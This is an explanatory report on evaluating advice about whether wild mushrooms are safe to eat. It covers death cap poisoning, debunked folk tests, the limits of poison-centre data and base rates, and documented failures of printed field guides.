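# Evaluating AI advice where one error can kill and users cannot check it

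## What makes mushroom advice deadly and hard to check

Advice on whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat is usually right, occasionally fatal when wrong, and nearly impossible for the recipient to check. Foragers have long got this advice from relatives, neighbours, books and local experts, and many now ask a phone app or a chatbot. Most of the mushrooms they pick would do them no lasting harm, but a few species kill, and the most notorious, the death cap (*Amanita phalloides*), looks much like several edible ones. Doctors and poison centres have documented poisonings for decades, so mushrooms are a good case for studying the wider problem of people acting on advice they cannot test.

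In late 2016 a 37-year-old man picked two wild mushrooms in Santa Rosa, California, cooked one and ate it. About ten hours later he began to vomit. He is patient A in *Amanita phalloides Mushroom Poisonings* (Vo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017). He gave the hospital the uncooked mushroom, and a mycologist, a specialist in fungi, identified it as a death cap. He recovered and went home after six days. The paper does not record whether he had asked anyone about the mushrooms beforehand. If he had asked whether he could eat them, he would have needed the identification that the mycologist made after the meal.

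### From the find to the meal

A forager goes through the same steps whoever gives the advice. The forager picks a mushroom, photographs or describes it, gets a species name, is told whether that species is edible, eats the mushroom, and then stays well or falls ill. An error can occur at any step.

A fatal mistake can happen before anyone asks for advice. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) lists accidental mixing of edible and toxic mushrooms among the routes to poisoning. A correct answer about a photographed mushroom applies only to that mushroom, not to the others in the basket. The California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* also warns that the deadly species can resemble grocery-store mushrooms at some stages of growth.

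The photograph or description then loses information. In *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张 and 胡, 2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, Wang Shouxian, the head of a mushroom research station, compares a deadly white amanita with the edible termite mushroom. The amanita has a ring on its stem and a cup at its foot. The termite mushroom has no ring, and a long root runs from it down to the termites' nest. The cup and the root are at or below ground level, so a forager who snaps the stem and photographs the cap from above leaves out much of what distinguishes the two. A Wuhan newspaper article, *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (长江日报, 2026), reports that a family of three fell ill after eating mushrooms that closely resembled termite mushrooms and that an AI tool had identified as non-toxic.

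Mushrooms are hard to name safely because some dangerous species resemble edible ones. *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care* (Smędra, Wochna and colleagues, 2022) describes a Polish man who mistook three death caps for parasol mushrooms. A name that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the people who fell ill in a Californian outbreak in 2025 and 2026 had previously foraged similar mushrooms abroad. *Mushroom Poisoning* (O’Malley and O’Malley), a chapter of a standard medical manual, calls identification difficult "even for highly knowledgeable people".

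Even correctly identifying a mushroom does not protect people if the information on whether it is edible is out of date. *Mushroom hunting and consumption in twenty-first century post-industrial Sweden* traces some of the poisonous mushrooms in Swedish baskets to handbooks, because mycologists can reclassify a species as dangerous after a book is printed. Smędra and colleagues, for example, still list *Tricholoma equestre*, the yellow knight, among the edible species that people confuse with death caps, although it has caused fatal muscle breakdown, a danger that O’Malley and O’Malley note for its genus.

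Most errors along this chain do little harm. Confusing two edible species does not hurt the eater, and calling an edible mushroom deadly only wastes a meal. The error that kills is an edible verdict on a deadly mushroom. An edible verdict is any answer that a user would reasonably take as permission to eat, even if it doesn't contain the word "edible". A bare species name is enough if the user knows, or looks up, that people eat that species.

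The person who gets the advice may then serve the mushrooms to people who never asked for it. In another case that Vo and colleagues describe, a stranger gave wild mushrooms to a 26-year-old woman, who grilled them for her husband, daughter, sister and a friend. All five fell ill. The 18-month-old daughter, who had eaten half a cap, needed a liver transplant and has permanent neurological damage.

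Four kinds of adviser supply the name, the label or both:

- A printed guide offers pictures, descriptions and labels that date from its printing, and leaves the matching to the reader.
- A human expert can handle the specimen, smell it and ask where it grew; Switzerland has official inspection points for the purpose, which Tox Info Suisse's *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox* calls the only safe way.
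- A photo app compares a picture with a stock of labelled pictures, proposes a species and looks up whether that species is toxic, so at no point does it test for poison.
- A chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary conversation, takes a description or a photograph and may deliver the name, the label and a recipe in a single reply.

### Amatoxin poisoning, hour by hour

Death caps and some related mushrooms contain amatoxins, poisons that attack the liver and that cooking does not destroy. Vo and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the world's mushroom deaths to these poisons. As little as 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight can kill, which is about 7 milligrams for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. A single mushroom can contain up to 15 milligrams, more than twice that amount.

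The eater has no symptoms for the first 6 to 40 hours, or about ten on average, according to *Acute Liver Failure Caused by Amanita phalloides Poisoning*. The toxins have no distinct smell or taste, according to *A Sensitive, Cell-Based Assay for Measuring Low-Level Biological Activity of α-Amanitin*, and they do not irritate the gut. They pass from the gut into the liver, where they block RNA polymerase II, an enzyme that cells need to make proteins. Without new proteins, the liver cells die.

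Vomiting, cramps and watery diarrhoea follow, typically for 12 to 24 hours and sometimes for two days. Blood tests may still look normal. Patient A's liver values were normal when he reached hospital, about 20 hours after his meal. Two days after the meal, his level of one enzyme that leaks out of dying liver cells was 6,159 units per litre, against a normal maximum of 41.

Then the patient feels better. Vo and colleagues place this improvement at 24 to 36 hours after the meal and *Amanita phalloides-Associated Liver Failure* places it at 36 to 48 hours, while O'Malley and O'Malley describe a lull of a few days. All three agree that the improvement is false and that liver damage continues throughout. Liver failure typically sets in three to five days after the meal, with bleeding, confusion and often kidney failure. Death can come as late as the sixth to eighth day, according to *The most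 dreadful mushroom toxins*. Even with treatment, 10% to 20% of poisoned people die.

So an eater can wrongly conclude that they are safe at hour five, when no symptoms have appeared, and again when the vomiting stops. The toxin has usually been acting for hours by the time nausea starts. The California Department of Public Health warns that treatment is harder from then on, and Dimitrova and colleagues want doctors to start it before any symptoms if the patient has a credible history of eating such a mushroom. Early treatment depends on somebody suspecting the mushrooms, but *Amanitins*, a review of the toxins, points out that the longer the delay before symptoms, the less the eater thinks about the mushrooms.

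Doctors can miss the connection too. The sister in the Californian household went to an emergency department before the others did. Staff there diagnosed gastroenteritis, gave her fluids and sent her home, and she later needed a liver transplant. The Polish forager suspected a death cap, and within about nine hours of eating he told an ambulance crew about the mushrooms. The crew treated him for abdominal pain and high blood pressure and left him at home. Over the following days a dispatcher twice told him to drink water, and he also ended up needing a liver transplant.

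The delay before symptoms gives some indication of the danger, but only to someone who knows how to interpret it. Mushrooms that cause illness within two hours are generally less dangerous than those that take more than five, so feeling well for the first few hours after eating wild mushrooms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The rule has exceptions. A meal can include both fast-acting and slow-acting toxic species, and among people who have eaten death caps, a shorter delay is associated with worse poisoning.

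### Why cooking and folk tests do not help

Cooking does not destroy amatoxins, although it is a sensible precaution with many mushrooms. Tox Info Suisse notes that some edible species are easier to tolerate after enough heating. *Toxic Effects of Amanitins* explains that amatoxins also withstand freezing, drying, stomach acid and digestive enzymes. They dissolve readily in water, so they can pass into the broth. One of the patients in California, a 22-year-old man who thought he was taking psychedelic mushrooms, suffered liver injury after swallowing only a "shot" of mushroom juice.

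According to folk tests, a poisonous mushroom will tarnish a silver spoon in the pan or turn garlic or onion dark. The government of Catalonia says that the garlic and silver test has no scientific basis, and Tox Info Suisse says that no simple chemical reaction separates poisonous mushrooms from harmless ones. Silver tarnishes in contact with sulphides, which safe foods such as eggs give off. Slug bites don't show that a mushroom is safe, since slugs eat death caps with little apparent effect. Tasting a small piece and waiting fails because symptoms are delayed, by 2 to 17 days for some deadly webcaps (another group, which destroys the kidneys).

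Such tests have appeared in medical writing as well as in folk advice. *Poisonous Mushrooms*, a note in a medical journal of 1856, told readers to cook an onion with their mushrooms and, if the onion stayed white, to eat "without any fear". A worthless test could survive for years if most of the mushrooms people cook are harmless, because each safe meal would seem to confirm it. Careless advice from a neighbour or an app would gain trust in the same way.

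### Lethal-tail domains

A field of advice in which most errors are harmless but a rare one can kill is a lethal-tail domain. Three properties define it:

1. The harm is rare but irreversible.
2. The user cannot check the advice before acting on it.
3. Feedback on a wrong answer comes late or never.

The second property, verifiability, is the degree to which a user can test advice before acting on it, without too much trouble or expense. Mushrooms can be checked, but few people about to cook what they have picked will use the tests available. A spore print, the pattern that a cap leaves on paper, can take up to a day and needs someone who can interpret it. Dimitrova and colleagues describe DNA tests that recognise particular toxic species in 40 to 90 minutes, but these require a laboratory.

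Most wrong identifications probably never produce any feedback. If an adviser mistakes one edible mushroom for another, the user enjoys the meal and trusts the adviser a little more. If the mushroom is deadly, the user finds out days later in a hospital, and the adviser may never hear of it.

Some medical questions carry similar risks. People with rheumatoid arthritis take low-dose methotrexate once a week, and a patient who takes the same tablet every day on bad advice can suffer fatal bone marrow damage, with warning signs appearing only after several doses. This advice is easier to check, though, because a pharmacist can settle the question in a minute. Snake identification is closer to the mushroom case. In South Asia, the common krait resembles the harmless wolf snake. A krait's bite can be almost painless, and paralysis may set in hours later. Someone who picks up a krait after being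 told it is a wolf snake, and isn't bitten, still doesn't find out whether the advice was right.

### Setting verdicts against the truth

To judge an adviser in such a domain, evaluators have to count its verdicts on dangerous and harmless cases separately. In an invented example, foragers show an adviser 100 mushrooms, 5 deadly and 95 harmless. For simplicity, the adviser always answers, and no mushroom causes only a stomach upset.

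| | Deadly | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible verdict | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Warning | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The single mushroom at the top left is a false reassurance, an edible verdict on something dangerous. The 19 harmless mushrooms that drew a warning are false alarms. The miss rate is the share of deadly specimens that receive an edible verdict, here 1 in 5, or 20%. But for someone who has just received an edible verdict, the chance that it is false is 1 in 77, because one of the adviser's 77 edible verdicts was false.

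The two numbers differ because of the base rate, the share of cases that are dangerous before anyone gives advice. Here it is 5 in 100. Liu Yu, a mushroom researcher whom 张 and 胡 interviewed, puts China's recorded large fungi at about 4,000 species, of which 400 to 600 are poisonous. Those counts don't reveal the base rate for foragers, which is the share of the mushrooms people pick that are deadly. That share changes with the place and the weather. Mycologists in the San Francisco area reported an unusually large bloom of death caps days before California's poison centre heard of patient A.

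Suppose such a bloom raises the number of deadly mushrooms from 5 in 100 to 20, while the adviser still misses one deadly mushroom in five and raises a false alarm over one harmless mushroom in five. It now calls 4 deadly mushrooms and 64 harmless ones edible. The adviser is no less accurate than before, but the chance that a mushroom it calls edible is deadly has risen from 1 in 77 to 1 in 17.

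## How often people are poisoned, and what poison centre records leave out

Anyone judging an adviser needs to know the base rate, but most data on mushroom poisoning comes from poison centres, the telephone services that advise the public and hospitals about toxic substances. These centres usually record a case only after someone has swallowed a mushroom, so their data can show how many people were harmed, but not how many deadly mushrooms foragers picked and threw away or how many meals of wild mushrooms caused no harm.

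### How a call becomes a record

In the United States, regional poison centres send their cases to a shared database, the National Poison Data System. According to the *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023), a nurse or pharmacist trained in toxicology takes calls from parents, patients and hospital doctors, gives advice and enters each case. The record usually reaches the database within about five minutes. Staff may phone back later to find out how the patient fared.

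Poison centre staff first classify each call as an exposure or an information request. An exposure is any reported contact with a substance, whether or not it caused harm, so a toddler who may have bitten a mushroom on the lawn counts as one. A forager who calls to ask whether a mushroom is safe before eating it has made an information request. Counts of exposures omit such calls, although they are the ones most like a question to an app or chatbot.

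For an exposure, staff code the substance, the reason and the outcome. The outcome has five main grades:

- No effect: the patient developed no symptoms.
- Minor effect: the symptoms bothered the patient little and generally cleared up quickly, like a passing stomach upset.
- Moderate effect: the symptoms were more pronounced or lasted longer, and usually called for some treatment, but did not threaten life.
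- Major effect: the symptoms threatened life or left significant lasting disability.
- Death: the patient died of the exposure or of a direct complication.

Many cases never get one of these grades. *Trends in Mushroom Exposures Reported to the Florida Poison Information Center Network* (Chen, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,995 exposures from 2014 to 2024. In 464 of them, staff thought the mushroom might be toxic but could not follow the patient to an outcome. In another 388, they did not follow up because they expected little or no harm. These two groups make up 28% of the cases. Even when staff do follow up, a call on the second day after a death cap meal could reach someone in the false recovery, who would say they felt better.

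Poison centre records are weakest on species. Florida's centres coded 76.7% of their mushroom exposures as unknown, including all three deaths. Staff there try to obtain photographs, but Chen and colleagues could not determine from the records which cases had one, and the centres do not record which cases a mycologist saw. Identification is incomplete even when doctors suspect the deadliest toxins. AACT's *Question of the Day* (2020), from the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology, summarises a review of 148 suspected poisonings with cyclopeptides, the chemical family that includes amatoxins. A mycologist identified the mushroom in only 25 of them and confirmed the suspicion in 20.

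### American exposures and French poisonings

*Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology* reports that US poison centres logged 133,700 mushroom exposures from 1999 to 2016, about 7,428 a year. Children under six accounted for 62% of them. While 86% of exposures caused no harm or only minor harm, there were 704 severe poisonings and 52 deaths. That is about 39 severe poisonings and three deaths a year, or about one death for every 2,600 exposures.

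That last figure does not measure the risk of eating a wild mushroom on bad advice. Most of the children in the series were probably exploring a garden, and nobody had identified anything for them. Most of the people who died were older adults who had poisoned themselves by accident.

Recreational drug use also makes the series harder to interpret. In Florida, 15.6% of the exposures involved psychoactive mushrooms. Four in five of these were intentional, and they accounted for 17 of the 51 major effects. The rate of these exposures rose by about 34% a year after 2018. The newest national report, for 2024, highlights a related trend in exposure to processed psychedelic mushroom products, such as chocolates and gummies. According to Devitt's (2026) summary, *America's Poison Centers Annual Report Shows Rising Complexity in Poisoning Exposure Cases*, centres received 1,195 reports of exposure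 to these products between January 2023 and June 2025, and nearly 70% of those cases needed care in a healthcare facility.

Wayne State University's *Mushrooms’ popularity is booming, but so are poisonings, experts warn* reports about 6,500 mushroom calls for all of 2022 and more than 7,250 for January to October 2023. This rise is poor evidence that identification advice is getting worse, because the extra callers may include both people who misidentified a mushroom they picked for dinner and people who ate a mushroom chocolate bar.

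The French figures better reflect people who eat mushrooms they have foraged. Sinno-Tellier, Bruneau and colleagues (2019), in *National Surveillance of Food Poisoning from Mushrooms*, counted 10,625 accidental poisonings in mainland France from 2010 to 2017. The average patient was 45 years old, only 3.3% were under five, and half of the cases occurred in groups. Boletes, which include the popular cep, were recorded most often, in 26% of cases. However, the centres could not confirm what anyone had eaten, and about 30% of the records name no species.

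France had between 11 and 44 severe cases a year in that period, and between zero and five deaths. Amatoxins, which cause the liver poisoning typical of death caps, were responsible for 68.2% of the deaths, and muscarine, which causes a syndrome of heavy sweating, for the other 31.8%. Those percentages fit only a total of 22 deaths, 15 from amatoxins and 7 from muscarine. An adviser that had learned to recognise only mushrooms containing amatoxins would have missed the cause of almost a third of the deaths.

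Changes in the number of deaths from year to year mean very little. At an average of 2.75 deaths a year, chance alone would produce a year without any about once in 16 years, so one such year is no sign that foragers or their advisers have improved. The number of severe cases, however, varies too much for chance to explain. If the underlying risk had stayed constant at about 30 severe cases a year, most years would have had between about 20 and 41, and a year with only 11 would have been extremely unlikely. The underlying risk must have changed between those years, presumably because the mushroom crop or the number of people picking changed.

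Deaths and cases can also move in opposite directions. Whitworth (2026) reports in *China records spike in mushroom poisoning cases with more than 2,100 patients* that in 2025 China had its most patients in six years and its fewest deaths.

### The Californian outbreak of 2025 and 2026

California's poison centres usually hear of fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year. On 18 November 2025, doctors called them about a 36-year-old man and his 38-year-old sister who had eaten mushrooms that a relative had picked. They fell ill several hours after the meal and waited four days before going to hospital. Both recovered. By 29 November the centres knew of 11 suspected cases. By 6 January there were 35, with three deaths, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Death Cap Mushrooms Linked to Three Deaths, Three Liver Transplants* (2026).

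Brandecker and colleagues counted 39 patients up to 17 March 2026 in their account of the outbreak for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Of these, 32 recovered, three received liver transplants and four died. It was the largest outbreak of its kind reported in California and the largest in the United States in decades. The state's previous major outbreak, in December 2016, had 14 cases.

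All four who died were men, aged 29 to 67. The 45-year-old had picked his mushrooms in a national park, and two relatives who ate less of them survived. The 67-year-old ate a single large mushroom. The 29-year-old ate 20 from a local forest, and an emergency department sent him home with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis. He came back the next day and died four days later. The 49-year-old had eaten mushrooms like ones he knew from Mexico.

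Experience like his was common among the patients. Between them, they spoke at least six languages besides English: Spanish, Mixteco, Mam, Ukrainian, Russian and Mandarin. Most of those who stated a preferred language chose Spanish, according to the California Department of Public Health.

Patients who had foraged abroad had relied on their own memory of safe meals as a kind of advice. Years of safe meals in one country are evidence about that country's mushrooms. These patients may never have had to rule out the western destroying angel (*Amanita ocreata*), a relative of the death cap that is native to California and poisoned five of the 39 patients. This explanation fits less well for anyone who learned to forage in Ukraine or Russia, because the death cap is native to Europe. The increase in risk from experience abroad also can't be calculated without a count of the foragers with the same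 background who picked mushrooms that winter and stayed well.

Some of the patients had made no identification. A family of four, with children aged six and eight, ate western destroying angels from a regional park. The fifth person poisoned by that species ate mushrooms someone else had picked 150 miles away. A homeless woman ate mushrooms from a bag she found on top of a garbage can. One patient reported eating the mushrooms for lack of other food, and better identification advice might not have helped that patient.

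The outbreak picked up again in spring. The California Department of Public Health's *CDPH Warns of Rising Illnesses from Ongoing Unseasonal Bloom* (2026) reported 50 cases by 22 May, with four deaths and four transplants. Twelve of the cases were new since mid-April. Adding those 12 to the earlier 39 gives 51 rather than 50, presumably because the two counts used slightly different rules.

### How many of the poisoned die

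Case fatality, the share of poisoned people who die, depends heavily on who is counted as poisoned. The German figures below come from hospital billing data in *Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology*. The number of deaths among the 148 suspected cyclopeptide cases is calculated from the 8.8% mortality that AACT gives.

| Place and period | Who counts as a case | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 cases |
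|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999–2016 | Anyone with a reported exposure | 133,700 | 52 | 0.4 |
| France, 2010–2017 | Accidental poisonings | 10,625 | 22 | 2 |
| Germany, 2000–2018 | Hospital stays | 4,412 | 22 | 5 |
| United States, 2008–2018 | Suspected cyclopeptide poisonings | 148 | 13 | 88 |
| California, November 2025 – March 2026 | Hospital patients with signs of amatoxin liver injury | 39 | 4 | 103 |

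The last rate is more than 250 times the first, mainly because the criteria for including cases get stricter from one row to the next, so the harmless cases drop out. Differences in medicine or in mushrooms could explain only a little of the gap.

The last two rows are the relevant ones for someone who has eaten a death cap after being told it was edible. Their death rates are at or just below the usual estimate of 10% to 20%, but neither is precise. With four deaths among 39 patients, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The Californian case definition also required a hospital stay and evidence of liver injury, so it excluded anyone who ate a death cap and recovered after a day of vomiting, which makes the poisoning look deadlier than it is. Missed diagnoses make it look less deadly, because a death from liver failure isn't counted if no doctor asks about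 mushrooms.

### What never reaches the record

Anyone who publishes from the American database must include a disclaimer, printed in America's Poison Centers' *NPDS Non-Member Data Request Form*, that the data do not cover all US exposures and that the organisation cannot completely verify every report. Calling a poison centre is voluntary, and Chen and colleagues think doctors are less likely to call about straightforward cases, and that hospitals with their own toxicologists may call only about severe ones. According to National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*, the annual totals also leave out people who used an online tool instead of the telephone.

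Other sources catch some of the missing cases. *Health Care Utilization and Outcomes Associated with Accidental Poisonous Mushroom Ingestions* (Gold, Kiernan and colleagues, 2021) uses hospital databases and insurance claims, which can include cases that nobody reported to a poison centre. These records still miss poisonings that doctors don't recognise. The 29-year-old Californian's first visit, for example, would have been recorded as gastroenteritis. The North American Mycological Association, a federation of mushroom clubs, also runs a register, which had 3,000 voluntary reports from the early 1970s to January 2025, according to an article in the magazine Fungi. A third of those concern animals, so the register has averaged about 40 human cases a year, compared with the thousands that poison centres log. California is working to make amatoxin poisoning reportable, which would require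 doctors to notify the state.

The worst gap for judging advisers is that the standard record does not show where the mushroom's identification came from. The American reason codes distinguish suicide attempts, medication errors, workplace accidents and bites, but they do not separate a forager who misread a field guide from one who got wrong advice from a neighbour, an app or a chatbot. Brandecker and colleagues describe how several patients got their mushrooms, but not whether any of them had consulted a book, an app or an expert first.

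Some forms collect more detail. The American College of Medical Toxicology's *Natural Toxin Subregistry* (2017) is a questionnaire that covers how the mushroom was prepared and, if the patient mistook it for something else, what they had meant to pick. The second answer would show which lookalikes confuse people. French investigators also recorded how people had tried to identify their mushrooms. Some of the 1,363 people who fell ill between July and December 2024 had used books, smartphone apps, the internet, friends or experts, according to Food Safety News' *Hundreds poisoned by mushrooms in France*. Even an exact count of the patients who used each method would not show which method is most dangerous. If 50 had used an app and 10 had asked an expert, apps might be more dangerous, or five times as many foragers might use them.

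The records also count people poisoned rather than wrong identifications, and one wrong identification can poison several people. The five Californians who ate western destroying angels fell ill from two separate foraging trips, so there may have been only two wrong identifications. In France, where half the cases were group cases, the number of mistakes must be well below the number of patients. Anyone who estimates an app's error rate by dividing poisonings by questions answered would have to correct for this first.

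### The missing denominator

Poison centres record poisonings and deaths but not how many meals of wild mushrooms people eat, so their data alone can't establish the risk per meal. Americans might eat one million such meals a year or 20 million. Both figures are pure guesses, and the data fit them equally well. At three deaths a year, the risk would be one death in about 330,000 meals on the first guess and one in nearly seven million on the second.

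Even the risk per meal would not be the base rate, because foragers have already discarded the mushrooms they judged, or were advised, to be dangerous. If foragers in a district pick many death caps but nearly always recognise them before eating them, the poison centre will record very few poisonings. A new app that replaced the foragers' judgement would then be used on far more deadly specimens than one would expect from the poisoning figures.

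Records from inspection points like Switzerland's could close this gap, because an inspector sees the basket before anyone cooks it. The records would give a base rate only if inspectors wrote down how many mushrooms they looked at as well as how many deadly ones they removed. In France, Sinno-Tellier and colleagues regard pharmacists and mycological associations as essential local partners.

They would also have to count both the death caps and the baskets that contain them. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 baskets of 40 mushrooms each and find ten death caps, all in four baskets. One mushroom in 4,000 is then a death cap, and one basket in 250 contains at least one. The first figure suits a test of an app that judges one photograph at a time. The second matters to a family cooking a whole basket, since one death cap is enough to poison the meal.

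Either figure would need some correction before anyone applied it to foragers in general. People who visit an inspector are probably more careful than average, so their baskets may be safer. But some may bring only the mushrooms they have doubts about, which would make the share of deadly ones look too high. These biases seem manageable compared with the problem in poison centre records, which don't count safe mushrooms at all and so can't provide a base rate, however many years they cover.

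### A national average in a wet week

Even if somebody worked out a national base rate, it would be a poor guide for a tool that people use in one region after rain. In another invented example, foragers across a country pick 100,000 mushrooms in a year, and 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000, are deadly. But 2,000 of the mushrooms come from one stretch of coast during a few wet weeks, and 40 of those are deadly. That is 1 in 50, or 40 times the national average. Among the other 98,000 mushrooms, 1 in 9,800 is deadly. The national average therefore understates the danger for the few people who forage on that coast in those weeks and overstates it nearly fivefold for everybody else.

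Real poisonings cluster like this. Of the 1,363 French patients in the second half of 2024, 715 fell ill in October and 55 in December. Fortune (2024) reported that calls in Minnesota about possible mushroom exposures rose from 26 between April and July 2023 to 90 in the same months of 2024, after a warm, wet start to the summer across much of the Midwest. California, which usually has fewer than five suspected amatoxin cases a year, had 35 in seven weeks.

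These jumps do not by themselves show that the base rate rose, because rain brings up edible mushrooms as well as deadly ones and also brings out foragers. If all the mushrooms doubled and twice as many people went picking, poisonings would rise steeply while the share of deadly specimens stayed the same. There is better evidence that the share rose in California, where mycologists in the San Francisco area reported very large blooms of *Amanita* species in particular, though nobody measured how much the share changed.

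Adjusting for region and season would help, though last year's pattern may not hold. Death caps should have been declining in California by May 2026, but they were still abundant. Cases also came from counties where such mushrooms had been uncommon. A tool that relaxed its warnings in April, or outside the usual counties, would have done so just as the second wave of poisonings began. Even afterwards, the state could not fully map the danger, because it knew where the mushrooms had grown in only 35 of the 50 cases.

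The San Francisco broadcaster KQED returned to the subject on 2 December in *Foraging for Mushrooms?* (2026), with El Niño rains expected. For a tool used there this winter, mycologists' reports of what is fruiting in the local parks would be a better guide to the base rate than any national total. Poison centre calls would come later, because nobody phones until someone has picked and eaten a death cap and the poison has had most of a day to act.

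## How printed identification guides have failed

Poison centres rarely record the source of a mushroom's identification, so the evidence on printed guides comes mostly from a lawsuit, a recall and toxicology papers. A good guide has an advantage over many other advisers because a careful reader can check its answer against the mushroom.

### What a reader can check

A good guide is built around a key, a series of questions about the mushroom that the reader answers in order. Does it have gills or pores? Do the gills touch the stem? Is there a cup at the base of the stem? Each answer rules out some species, and the last leads to a description to compare with the specimen. *Mushrooms Demystified* (Arora, 1986) has keys to more than 2,000 species in 1,056 pages, plus a checklist of 70 common and distinctive ones for beginners.

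A good guide also explains how to rule out lookalikes. The edible deer mushroom and the deadly galerina, which contains amatoxins, both grow on wood. According to *Mushrooming Risk*, a report on AI and foraging by the consumer group Public Citizen, the deer mushroom's gills stop short of the stem, while the galerina's are broadly attached to it. Someone who has mistaken a galerina for a deer mushroom can turn it over and see the error. The galerina also typically has a faint ring on its stem, but this can fade with age. A guide therefore has to explain that a ring rules out the deer mushroom, but a missing ring doesn't rule out the galerina.

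A guide's region determines which lookalikes it has to include. A guide to one state can leave out species that don't grow there, which makes its key shorter and easier to use. But the key can only lead to species it includes, so a mushroom from somewhere else will fit none of the entries or, worse, seem to fit one.

Some guides give the reader very little to check. The Australian National Botanic Gardens describe the *Pilz-Lineal*, a folding sheet published in Germany in about 1947, with small pictures and very brief descriptions of 30 species. According to a verse on its cover, people who did not understand mushrooms could use it to learn the name of their find and whether they could eat it.

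Even the best identification key only lets readers check a mushroom's name. They have to trust the guide about whether the species is edible, because a mushroom's appearance doesn't show whether its species is poisonous.

### A disputed description and two liver transplants

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went picking and used the descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. They cooked and ate what they found, became critically ill, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book was wrong and misleading about how to identify the deadliest species. Putnam won, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

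The opinion does not name the mushrooms, although liver failure suggests amatoxins. The court also did not decide whether the book was wrong, because it ruled that Putnam would not be liable even if it was. The case is therefore good evidence that people trusted a guide and were badly hurt, but weaker evidence that the guide misdescribed a species, since the readers might have misapplied a correct description.

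The readers first argued that the book was a defective product. Under American product liability law, the seller of a defective product can owe damages even after taking every possible care. The court confined that rule to physical things and held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The readers compared the book to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass, which is "pure thought and expression". This distinction seems strained, because a forager checks a specimen against a description much as a pilot uses a chart. The judges also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product, which could matter for identification apps.

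The other main argument was negligence. The Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes, and that imposing one would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also refused to require a warning, since Putnam could not know what to warn about without checking the text. Putnam had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. The court followed the same reasoning two years later in *Sinai v. Books*.

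A publisher may take on such a duty voluntarily. The court cited a California ruling that the magazine *Good Housekeeping* could be liable for a defective product it had examined and given a seal of approval. A publisher that tested a mushroom guide and guaranteed the result could therefore face more legal risk than one that had tested nothing, which gives publishers a reason not to test.

### A wrong caption and a borrowed region

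A book can also be wrong when its makers know the right answer. The 1991 edition of the *Petit Larousse en couleurs*, a French dictionary, had a colour illustration on page 203 that labelled three highly poisonous mushrooms as harmless. Time magazine reported that Larousse suspended sales and recalled the 180,000 copies it had already distributed so it could add correction stickers. The danger was probably limited, because few people would take a 1,700-page dictionary foraging. The correction was also fairly simple, because every copy had the same mistake on the same page.

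Cases of people using a guide in the wrong region are harder to document. The Putnam case looks like one, since two British authors wrote the encyclopedia and the readers bought it in the United States, but the court did not attribute the poisoning to a regional mismatch. The risk is still real, because a British author writing a guide for Britain would have little reason to warn readers about California's western destroying angel.

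A field guide to Rhode Island that Public Citizen bought and examined is a clearer case of a guide that did not match its region, though no poisoning has been reported from it. Several pages came directly from a talk that Dennis Desjardin, a mycologist in San Francisco, gave at a Pacific food-safety seminar in 2014. One photograph also appears on a website about Californian fungi. That photograph may do no harm, because it shows a deer mushroom, which grows on both coasts. But a buyer would take "Rhode Island" on the cover to mean that somebody had chosen the species and lookalikes for that state.

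### When an edible species becomes a deadly one

People in Europe had eaten the yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) since medieval times, and it had been known worldwide as tasty and safe, according to Science News. In 2001, French researchers described 12 people whom it appeared to have poisoned over nine years, three of them fatally. The patients had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that releases the contents of dying cells into the blood. The researchers also fed mushroom powder or extract to mice for three days and found similar muscle damage. France, Spain and Italy were among the countries that then declared the species poisonous.

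*The Yellow Knight Fights Back* defends the mushroom as edible. *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species*, a 2020 review, adds four similar cases from Lithuania, one of them fatal, but notes that the reports do not explain in detail how the species was identified. It also reports similar effects in mice from other species considered edible. The review found no reports of poisoning in North America, where people also pick the yellow knight. In the European cases, people had typically eaten large amounts several days in a row, so a normal portion may be much safer. *The Anticancer Potential of Edible Mushrooms*, a more recent review of Polish species, still finds no clear consensus on whether it is edible.

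The angel wing (*Pleurocybella porrigens*), a traditional food in Japan, lost its reputation as a safe mushroom faster. In the autumn of 2004, 59 people developed acute encephalopathy, a sudden disorder of the brain, and 17 of them died, according to *RNA-Seq analysis of the fruiting bodies and mycelia of angel-wing mushroom*. (*A New Omics Data Resource of Pleurocybella porrigens for Gene Discovery* reports 55 poisonings and also 17 deaths.) The health ministry set up a study group, which disbanded in 2006 without finding the cause. In 2023 researchers showed that two substances from the mushroom, acting together, can break down proteins. This may be how the mushroom caused the illness, but it doesn't explain why people fell ill in 2004 after eating the species safely for so long.

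Many of the patients had chronic kidney failure. *Mushroom Poisoning: A Case Series With a Literature Review* gives details for Akita prefecture, which had 24 of the cases and eight of the deaths. Four of the 24 did not have kidney disease, so a guide that warned only kidney patients would have missed some people at risk. One of the 24 had eaten a different mushroom, maitake, which shops in many countries sell.

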